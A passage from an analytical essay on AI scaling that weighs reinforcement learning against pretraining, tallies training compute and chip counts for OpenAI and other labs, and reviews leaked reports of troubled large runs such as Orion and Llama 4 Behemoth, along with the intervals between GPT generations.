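The clearest evidence that RL worked is the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so most of the 22-point difference must come from later training and the longer reasoning it made possible.

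Before reasoning models, the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in 2026, which is only 17 points above o3.

Some outside analysts suspect that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, but this barely affects the comparison because the loss was about the same either way. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the base model could have improved at other kinds of text without affecting the result.

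OpenAI's loss figures for other models also support this view. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the curve too. That change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, since both models came after it.

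Progress across the industry sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time

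Separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit these three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers had not focused their RL on such tasks. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. It also cannot separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning, because developers scaled up both at about the same time.

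### How fast RL compute grew

RL compute started from a very small base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, with 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. At $2 an hour, the training would cost $200,000. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites Erdil's estimate that R1's whole RL phase cost about $1 million. Epoch AI's separate compute estimates for V3 and R1 imply that this phase used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of V3's compute. But even at the H800's full 16-bit speed, 100,000 hours would give only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the 18% is probably too high unless R1 needed much more RL than R1-Zero.

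Compute for reasoning training grew quickly from there. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* takes this to mean compute for reasoning training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives a general rate of tenfold growth every three to five months, starting from early RL phases that used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

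xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that its RL had caught up with pretraining. The chart had no numbers, however, and Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 put the RL at about 43% of pretraining. On either reading, little room remained for cheap growth. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute affects the total.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
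|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

In January 2025 Amodei suggested that developers had spent about $1 million per model on reinforcement learning (RL), or roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If RL compute then grew tenfold every four months, it would have reached GPT-4o's estimated total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in seven and a half months, around the time GPT-5 came out. After that, keeping up the pace would soon require total compute to grow nearly a thousandfold each year, while the largest runs had been growing about fivefold. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. Building enough environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices, was another constraint.

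### Whether RL scales poorly

Ord argues that RL was a good use of compute only because developers had done so little of it. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting o1 use 100 times more compute to answer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, moving from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

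Ord then compares RL with pretraining, citing estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more compute to answer. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as answering does for the same gain, it would take a millionfold increase in RL to match the 100-fold pretraining increase of an earlier GPT generation. He attributes this inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas an RL attempt can run to thousands of tokens and receive only a single pass-or-fail result. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP.

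The capability index gives him some support. In Epoch AI's version, o1 scores 143 and o3 scores 147. The tenfold increase in RL compute between them therefore added about 4 points, and most of the 22-point gain over GPT-4o had already come with the first reasoning models. But if that increase took RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the 4 points required only 9% more total compute.

Tripling pretraining compute is worth a 27-fold increase in RL compute on Ord's figures, but at most a threefold increase on Epoch AI's. Part of the difference arises because Ord credits the gains from longer reasoning to the compute used for answering, while Epoch AI includes them in its tenfold saving. Ord's approach is better for judging what a model costs to use, but Epoch AI's makes more sense for a developer deciding how to train one, because the base model could not have used the extra reasoning time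 well without RL.

The disagreement matters less for 2024 than it might seem. Suppose a model's ability grows with

ln P + w × ln R

where P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute and w is the value of multiplying R relative to multiplying P by the same factor. With P + R fixed, ability is highest when R = wP. Ord's figures make w one-third, so a quarter of training compute should go to RL. If tripling either one is equally useful, w is 1 and the best split is half and half. Either way, 1% was far too little, and Ord himself says that OpenAI got the early gains almost for free. The calculation also gives no reason to cut pretraining below half of the total, unless w is well above 1.

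### What the scaling studies found

Ord's rates come from a few company charts, mostly for one mathematics exam. Khatri and colleagues ran controlled experiments instead, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained models on mathematics problems, generating 16 attempts at each one, and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

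R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, R_C is the pass rate after RL compute C, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only nine times as much compute, but another tenfold increase adds less than 10% of the possible gain.

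On this curve, a developer who starts low gains faster than on Ord's straight line, then hits a ceiling that more compute alone cannot raise. But Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the method. In an early version of their recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer increased the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts slowed the early gains but led to a higher ceiling. OpenAI's steady gains over four tenfold increases in compute may therefore reflect a series of such changes and new training problems, in which case Ord's slope measures the effect of the company's research as well as its compute.

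The team also showed that the results of a good RL training recipe can be predicted. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run closely matched the second half. But even if the chips had run at full speed, that run would have used only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the RL compute implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4.

The most important result for pretraining is that RL worked better on a larger model. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, it beat their dense 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and that this relationship became more consistent as RL compute grew. *An Empirical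 Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for RL follows a power law in training compute, so developers can estimate that size from smaller runs.

RL and pretraining are therefore substitutes in the short run, since a developer can reach a given score with more of one and less of the other. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of RL. Over a longer period the two are complements, because a better base model raises what RL can achieve. A company that expected to do a lot of RL would have had more reason to pretrain a better base model once it had the time and hardware.

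### Whether RL displaced pretraining or filled a gap

The order of events rules out RL as the original cause of the pause. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Both models used less than twice GPT-4's estimated compute, and both came out before the first reasoning model. OpenAI was also probably training GPT-4.5 while it prepared o1 that summer, so it had not given up on larger pretraining runs.

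Anthropic's record weakens the case further. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the capability index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suggests was the same effect of large-scale RL arriving later. If so, Anthropic kept its Sonnet models near GPT-4's scale for a year or more before RL was speeding up their improvement that much.

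The argument that reinforcement learning displaced pretraining is much stronger for GPT-5. OpenAI had the chips to repeat a run of GPT-4.5's size, but it chose a smaller base model with more reinforcement learning and got a better product. That choice explains the roughly fourfold difference in estimated compute between the two models. OpenAI did not have enough chips to complete a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in time, so the choice does not explain why no such run took place.

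RL also suited the hardware that companies already had. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues used, some chips generate attempts while others update the model, and training worked well even when the generating chips were up to eight updates behind. Because training can work with such delays, the chips do not need connections as fast as those in a pretraining cluster, so developers could probably use smaller or more scattered groups of them. Companies could therefore use RL to keep improving their models while they waited for much larger data centers.

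This view assumes that OpenAI could have successfully scaled up pretraining if it had wanted to. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it basically common knowledge that the company tried for two years and failed. If that is right, RL looked like the better use of compute partly because OpenAI's larger pretraining runs were not working.

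## The view that large runs were tried and went wrong

If OpenAI did try for two years to scale up pretraining and fail, the cause could have been flawed data, software bugs or design changes that stopped working in larger models, rather than weak returns or a lack of chips. Such faults can be fixed, after which larger runs should again bring worthwhile gains. Most of the evidence for this view comes from leaks.

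### The SemiAnalysis claim

The best-known version of this view comes from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the leaked GPT-4 figures. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had carried out no successful full-scale pretraining run that led to a "broadly deployed" frontier model. They did not name a source.

OpenAI completed and released GPT-4.5, so the common shortened version of this claim, that it completed no large run at all, is wrong. The full claim is consistent with GPT-4.5 only because it is limited to models that were "broadly deployed". OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview and, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, announced its retirement a month and a half later. The full claim also assumes that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reused GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI has never confirmed,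 as Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* points out. If GPT-4.1 had a new and larger base model, as Li's knowledge test suggests, the claim is probably false.

Patel and colleagues made the claim in an article about Google's chips, citing OpenAI's trouble as a sign of how hard pretraining is on the hardware. But the problems leaked from OpenAI have more to do with data and training methods.

### Arrakis and Orion

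The first reported setback came soon after GPT-4. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI began work on Arrakis in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Fortune (2023) reported that the model fell short of expectations and that OpenAI dropped it by mid-2023.

The Wall Street Journal later connected Arrakis with Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported that OpenAI had made at least two large runs for the project and that both disappointed its researchers. Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, reprints most of the Journal's report, which gives this sequence:

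1. In mid-2023 OpenAI started a run, called Arrakis, that doubled as a test of a new design for Orion. It went so slowly that a full-sized run would have taken extremely long.
2. The researchers changed the design and looked for more varied data. In early 2024 they made a few smaller runs to build confidence.
3. In May 2024 they started the large run, which they expected to last until November.
4. They then found that the data was less varied than they had thought, which the smaller runs had not revealed. Having spent too much to start over, they added a wider range of data while the run continued.

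The Journal could not establish whether the added data helped. It put the cost of a six-month run at over $500 million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that GPT-4.5's cluster had about 63,000 H100s. Running that many for 180 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $540 million, so the two outside estimates are close.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarizes a second account, by The Information, which adds that some of OpenAI's changes to pretraining worked in smaller models but not in larger ones. As late as June 2025, OpenAI reportedly thought none of the models it was developing was good enough to be called GPT-5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that Orion was originally supposed to have that name.

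### Shallotpeat and Garlic

In an October 2025 internal memo, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman praised Google's recent work, particularly in pretraining. Wallstreetcn's *Ultraman internal letter exposed* (2025) relays The Information's report that Altman also promised staff a new model, Shallotpeat, with which OpenAI aimed to fix bugs it had encountered in pretraining.

Garlic was a separate model that used those fixes. In early December, The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the remarks, that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues Garlic was doing well against Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and reasoning. *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* (Sun, 2025) reports that Chen also said OpenAI had solved key problems in pretraining, could now give a smaller model knowledge that had previously required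 a much larger one, and had started on a bigger model.

If Chen was right, a better training recipe would have gotten more out of a model of GPT-4.5's size. But ordinary progress in training methods also lets smaller models hold more, so his remark does not show that a fault limited GPT-4.5. Chen was also speaking to worried colleagues, days before Altman declared a "code red" over Google's progress. Later reports fit what he said. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that OpenAI has overcome its pretraining problems.

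It is unclear which released models Shallotpeat and Garlic became. The Information suggested that Garlic might be released as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. But Garlic still needed post-training and safety tests in early December, and GPT-5.2 came out that month, so some outside analysts think GPT-5.2 was Shallotpeat.

OpenAI has confirmed little of this. Altman announced that GPT-4.5 was the model known internally as Orion (Fortune, 2025), and the engineers who trained it described their difficulties in a public talk. The reports of the flaw in Orion's data, the changes that failed at scale, and the remarks about Shallotpeat and Garlic all come from leaks. Outsiders inferred the links between these projects and later models.

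### What the GPT-4.5 team described

The engineers' talk shows how a large run can go wrong despite careful preparation. They began planning about two years before the release and spent about a year on preparation and test runs before the real run. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that they started from GPT-4's known configuration, added changes one at a time and checked that each still helped as the model grew.

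Such tests can miss a change that will stop helping. Suppose a new recipe removes 10% of the reducible loss in a run of 10²² FLOP, but from there its reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.17 instead of −0.18. At GPT-4.5's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 21,000 times as much compute, its reducible loss relative to the old recipe's is

0.9 × 21,000^0.01 ≈ 0.99

and almost the whole advantage has gone. A difference of 0.01 in the exponent is very hard to detect in small runs. The published and corrected fits of DeepMind's scaling law, which use much the same data, differ by 0.03. The GPT-4.5 team was itself surprised by how different parts of its work scaled, according to Deciphr AI.

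Hardware failures are a more predictable problem. The chips in a pretraining run normally work in step, so one failure can stop them all until the run restarts from a saved state. According to Hamamoto's summary, going from 10,000 to 100,000 chips makes failures somewhere in the system ten times as frequent, even though each part fails at the same rate. Suppose each chip fails once every five years. A cluster of 10,000 then has a failure about every four and a half hours, and one of 100,000 has a failure every 26 minutes. If restarting and repeating lost work takes ten minutes after each failure, the smaller cluster loses about 4% of its time and the larger one more than a quarter.

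Failures are also most common early in a new hardware generation. OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters and change how it stored and moved the model's state during training. At one point the estimated time to completion was about two years. It fell as the team fixed problems during the run, and some fixes helped more than expected.

One bug produced several symptoms that seemed unrelated. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in the basic summation function of PyTorch, the widely used software library on which OpenAI built its training code. Certain data made the function run rarely used code that accessed the wrong part of memory. Weights & Biases describes the errors as silent, meaning the software could produce wrong results without reporting a fault. Few other users would have triggered the bug often enough to notice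 it.

The team said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what its systems could keep running. It wanted much better fault tolerance before the next tenfold increase, including a training method designed to cope with failures. This looks achievable. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* describes keeping copies of each chip's state in the memory of other chips, so that a spare can take over without reading from slower storage. Google DeepMind has described doing something similar for Gemini. OpenAI has since developed a network technology called MRC, and one of its engineers says in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* that researchers no longer have to worry about their jobs failing.

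GPT-4.5's engineers said that the run met its target and that the loss kept falling predictably with scale. They had good reason to present their work favorably, but their account and the leaks can both be true, because a model can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint people who hoped to call it GPT-5. The leaks therefore don't show that the run failed. It took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", so another run like it would have drawn staff away from reasoning models.

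### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth, Meta's largest model, is a clearer case of a run that produced nothing the company wanted to sell. Meta announced it in April 2025 with about 2 trillion total parameters and also intended it to teach the company's smaller models (Crouse, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, 2025).

Meta had planned internally to release Behemoth that April, at its first AI conference for developers, but it moved the date to June and then to "fall or later", according to the Journal's reporting, cited in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Its engineers were struggling to improve the model, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that unspecified "training challenges" had hurt its performance. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model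 delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* describes the delay as indefinite. Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth since, and by August 2026 it was using a different family of models, Muse Spark, to compete.

Size alone probably didn't cause Behemoth's trouble. It used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained successfully the year before. The bigger changes were the switch from a dense to a mixture-of-experts design and the use of about twice as much text. A poor recipe seems more likely than a limit to scale, although the leaks are too vague to show what went wrong.

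### Whether the other companies had the same trouble

A mistake at OpenAI could explain OpenAI's pause, but not why Anthropic's models also stayed near GPT-4's scale. The leaks about the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus include no report of a technical failure. The model's disappointing gain could reflect a poor recipe, but it is equally consistent with low returns to scale or high serving costs.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Google's next Gemini also fell short in late 2024, despite more data and computing power. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the Altman memo, Google had also had difficulties in pretraining, but it overcame them before OpenAI did. The Information reported that improved pretraining made Gemini 3 so good in November 2025, while OpenAI was still struggling with it. SemiAnalysis had earlier attributed Google's lag to weaknesses in synthetic data, reinforcement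 learning and model design, all of which a company can improve without a larger run.

xAI is the main exception. It completed Grok 3 with an estimated 17 times GPT-4's compute, and no comparable reports of failed runs there seem to have emerged. A run somewhat larger than GPT-4.5's was therefore technically possible by early 2025, at least for a company that had all its chips at one site.

| Company | Large model | Outcome | Reported technical trouble |
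|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Orion (GPT-4.5) | Released, soon withdrawn | Narrow data, changes that failed at scale, software and hardware faults |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | Apparently never released | Unspecified training problems |
| Google | Next Gemini, late 2024 | Slower gains than expected | Unspecified pretraining difficulties |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus | Finished but never released | None |
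| xAI | Grok 3 | Released | None |

Failed runs explain part of the pause at OpenAI and probably at Meta. But Orion was a tenfold increase in scale, so even a perfect run would have left OpenAI far short of a hundredfold increase. GPT-4o came out in the same month that the large Orion run began, so problems in that run cannot explain GPT-4o's small scale, though the failure of Arrakis might. Technical trouble works best as an explanation of why OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on a base model of GPT-4.5's size. The case for reinforcement learning also explains that difference, which is roughly fourfold in compute.

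The two explanations are linked. According to the Journal, problems with Orion led OpenAI's researchers to reasoning models. But The Decoder dates OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning to the end of 2023, months before the large run started. So OpenAI did not pursue reasoning only as a fallback, although Orion's problems probably made it more attractive.

### Why a failed run looks like diminishing returns

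Outsiders can't easily tell a flawed run from a sound run with low returns. In both cases the model arrives late, costs a great deal and improves less than people hoped, and the company turns to other methods. Fortune concluded from what happened to Orion that OpenAI's scaling approach "had reached the top of the curve", but a flaw in the data could have had the same result.

A modest flaw can considerably distort the apparent scaling law. Suppose a run uses ten times as much compute as the previous one, but poor data makes it only as effective as a sound run with half its compute. The larger run would then remove 25% of the reducible loss, instead of the 34% that the corrected constants imply. An observer unaware of the flaw would calculate an exponent of −0.125 instead of −0.18, and would conclude that halving the reducible loss takes about 250 times as much compute, when a sound recipe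 needs about 50 times.

Compute counts usually leave out failed runs, so a company that abandons a large run and releases a small model looks the same as one that never tried a large run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute beyond the final runs of its released models. That could have paid for several failed runs of Orion's size, though most of it probably went to ordinary experiments.

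Usually only the developer can tell the two cases apart, by comparing the loss with its forecast or by fixing the fault and training again at the same scale. Bugs are also a convenient explanation for almost any disappointing model. Orion's narrow data may not have been purely a mistake, because the Journal's sources said that OpenAI could not find enough varied text on the public internet. Faults that appear only in the largest runs are also part of the difficulty of scaling. If each tenfold increase in scale takes two years and most of a company's staff, larger runs have become harder to justify even where the scaling law still holds.

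## Whether the gap after GPT-4 was unusually long

All six explanations assume there was a delay. But a model is late only relative to a normal interval, and OpenAI's earlier intervals ranged from eight months to almost three years.

### The record of models and chips

The release dates below come from Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), and the compute figures for the first four models come from Epoch AI. The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the earlier estimates.

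| Model | Release | Pretraining finished | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model before | Days since the model before | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 11, 2018 | – | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – | – | 8 |
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | – | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 106 | 248 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | – | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163 | 469 | 10,000 V100 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | August 2022 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 1,020 | 25,000 A100 |
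| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | About September 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 716 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – | About 5 × 10²⁵ | About 0.24 | 161 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | About July 2026 | 0.8 to 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 16 to 62 | 392 | Over 100,000 GB200 |

Ord's figure of about 70-fold for each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 implies that GPT-2 used roughly twice the compute shown here.

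The Astra row is a rough calculation, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives no compute figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). At 40% of peak for 90 days, that many chips deliver

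100,000 × 2.5 quadrillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or 37 times GPT-4's compute. Thompson estimates that pretraining ran from January to July 2026. Six months would give 74 times, and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, about 150 times. Some of that compute may have gone to reinforcement learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to say whether Astra was a new pretraining run.

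The second table gives the peak speed of each generation of Nvidia chips in trillions of FLOP per second. The number format is how many bits the chip uses to store each value. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less exact.

| Chip | Available in volume | 16-bit speed | Gain over the chip before | 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Late 2017 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | Second half of 2020 | 312 | 2.5 | – |
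| H100 | First half of 2023 | 989 | 3.2 | 1,979 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | First half of 2025 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 5,000 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 (planned) | About 4,000 | 1.6 | About 17,500 |

The availability dates are approximate because a few customers get chips long before the rest. For example, Nvidia gave OpenAI an early Blackwell system in October 2024, eight months before the first GB200 racks reached Abilene.

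### What a hundredfold step is made of

Training compute grew 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 2.5-fold, which together explain a factor of about 6. The remaining factor of 11 must have come from running the chips for longer and closer to their peak speed. If GPT-3's chips ran at a fifth of their peak, its training took about 15 days. GPT-4's took about 95 days at roughly 34% of peak. The number format probably added nothing, since 16-bit arithmetic was usual for both generations of chips.

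The next table compares that step with three ways of reaching 100 times GPT-4's compute.

| Factor | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 × GPT-4 on H100s | 100 × GPT-4 on GB200s | GB200s, 8-bit, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed (16-bit) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Number format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of peak | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of run | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Number of chips | 2.5 | 32 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
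| Chips needed | 25,000 | 790,000 | 310,000 | 82,000 |

In Transformer, Josh You estimated 800,000 chips, which matches the H100 column. The earlier figure of 680,000 is lower because it is based on the assumption that the chips reach 40% of peak.

Run length did more than any other factor to make GPT-4 possible, and OpenAI could not lengthen its runs that much again. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, partly because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Going from 95 days to nine months would multiply compute by 2.8, leaving a factor of about 35 to come from elsewhere. Better use of the chips offers little. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has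 data, the share of the chips' peak performance achieved in training rose only about 1.1-fold a year.

So most of the next step had to come from faster chips and more of them. GPT-4 needed one new chip generation and 2.5 times as many chips as GPT-3. A hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would take 32 times as many chips with the next generation, the H100. After two generations it would take 12.5 times as many, unless the developer switched to 8-bit arithmetic or trained for longer. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, which shows that the format works at scale, but some operations still need higher precision, so the actual speedup is less than twofold.

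Newer chips reduce the number of chips needed more than they reduce the total cost. Nesov's figures imply that each Blackwell chip at Abilene costs $100,000 to $112,000, including its share of the network and building. Per unit of 16-bit speed, that is nearly the same as the cost of an H100, so a system for the hundredfold run costs $31 billion to $36 billion with either chip. Even at $30,000 each, GPT-4's A100s would have cost $750 million, so the new system costs at least 40 times as much. Doing the run in 8-bit precision over six months lowers the system's cost to $8 billion or $9 billion, which is still more than ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

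### Why the early steps were quick

GPT-1 used eight GPUs when far larger systems already existed. According to Epoch AI, Google had used 800 GPUs and 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2016 for NASv3, an image-recognition project. That is more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 more than two years later. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used a third of GPT-3's compute seven months before GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI could therefore make its first two 100-fold increases in compute largely by moving to a scale others had already reached or nearly reached.

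That was no longer possible after GPT-4. PaLM, Google's large language model of April 2022, had used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI had already gone beyond the scale of hardware that others had used. Runs had also become much more expensive. At the rates that put GPT-4's run at $30 million, one a hundred times larger would cost $3 billion. At the same rates, GPT-1's training compute would cost about $25 today, GPT-2's $2,700 and GPT-3's $440,000, which a research group can raise without persuading anyone that the model will sell.

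The growth rates show the same change. Compute grew almost a thousandfold a year between GPT-1 and GPT-2, 53-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By You's calculation, a hundredfold step every two years requires tenfold growth a year, and one every three years requires nearly fivefold. Growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was already close to the slower of these rates. If OpenAI had kept up the 4.5-fold rate after releasing GPT-4, it would have released a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute around April 2026.

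### Which dates to count from

Measured by release dates, the gap after GPT-4 was not yet unusually long in mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, 143 days less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If GPT-5 had taken as long as GPT-4, it would have come out at the end of December 2025.

The gap after GPT-4 looks longer when measured from the end of training rather than from release. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI then waited about six months to launch it. GPT-4 therefore finished training 27 months after the GPT-3 paper, and somewhat more than that after GPT-3 finished training. By August 2025, another 36 months had passed, and no developer had yet had enough chips at one site to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. The gap was already perhaps half a year longer than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

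Even GPT-3's release has more than one date. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 but didn't open access to the public until November 2021. GPT-4 followed 16 months later. Someone who first used GPT-3 in late 2021 would have experienced a much faster pace than someone who had read the paper when it came out.

Product names are the least reliable guide to the length of the gap. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, as it reportedly once intended, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been 23 months instead of 29. GPT-6 followed GPT-5 after 13 months, which fits Altman's promise in August 2025 of a shorter wait. But according to Thompson, The Information reported a month before the launch of Astra that OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If OpenAI had chosen the second name, the same model would have come out, but there would have been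 no GPT-6 by September 2026.

### What three intervals can support

OpenAI made three steps of roughly a hundredfold before the supposed pause, and they took 248, 469 and 1,020 days. Three simple ways of extending the series give very different dates for the next one:

- The average, 579 days, puts it in October 2024.
- Repeating the last interval puts it in December 2025.
- Doubling the last interval, since each was about twice the one before, puts it in October 2028.

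An observer in mid-2025 could thus find the successor ten months late or more than three years early, depending on the rule, and the data are not enough to determine which rule is right. If the intervals had no trend and varied only by chance, the fourth would still have a one-in-four chance of being the longest, so even a record wait would have been weak evidence that anything had changed.

The rules are not equally plausible, however. The average uses the eight-month step from a model trained on eight GPUs to predict the wait for one that needs hundreds of thousands. Doubling fits the past intervals well, but there is no reason for it to continue indefinitely, and spending on data centers rose sharply after ChatGPT. Repeating the last interval is the most reasonable of the three, because GPT-4 was the only earlier model that OpenAI built near the limit of existing hardware, but this rule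 relies on a single case.

Google's models add a little evidence, because the intervals between its large increases in training compute lengthened at about the same time as OpenAI's. BERT-Large used 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in October 2018, and T5 used 118 times as much a year later. PaLM used 76 times as much as T5, but came 894 days after it. The choice of models is somewhat arbitrary, since Google released others in between, and the two companies' intervals are not independent, since both faced the same chip generations.

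### The missing model in mid-2025

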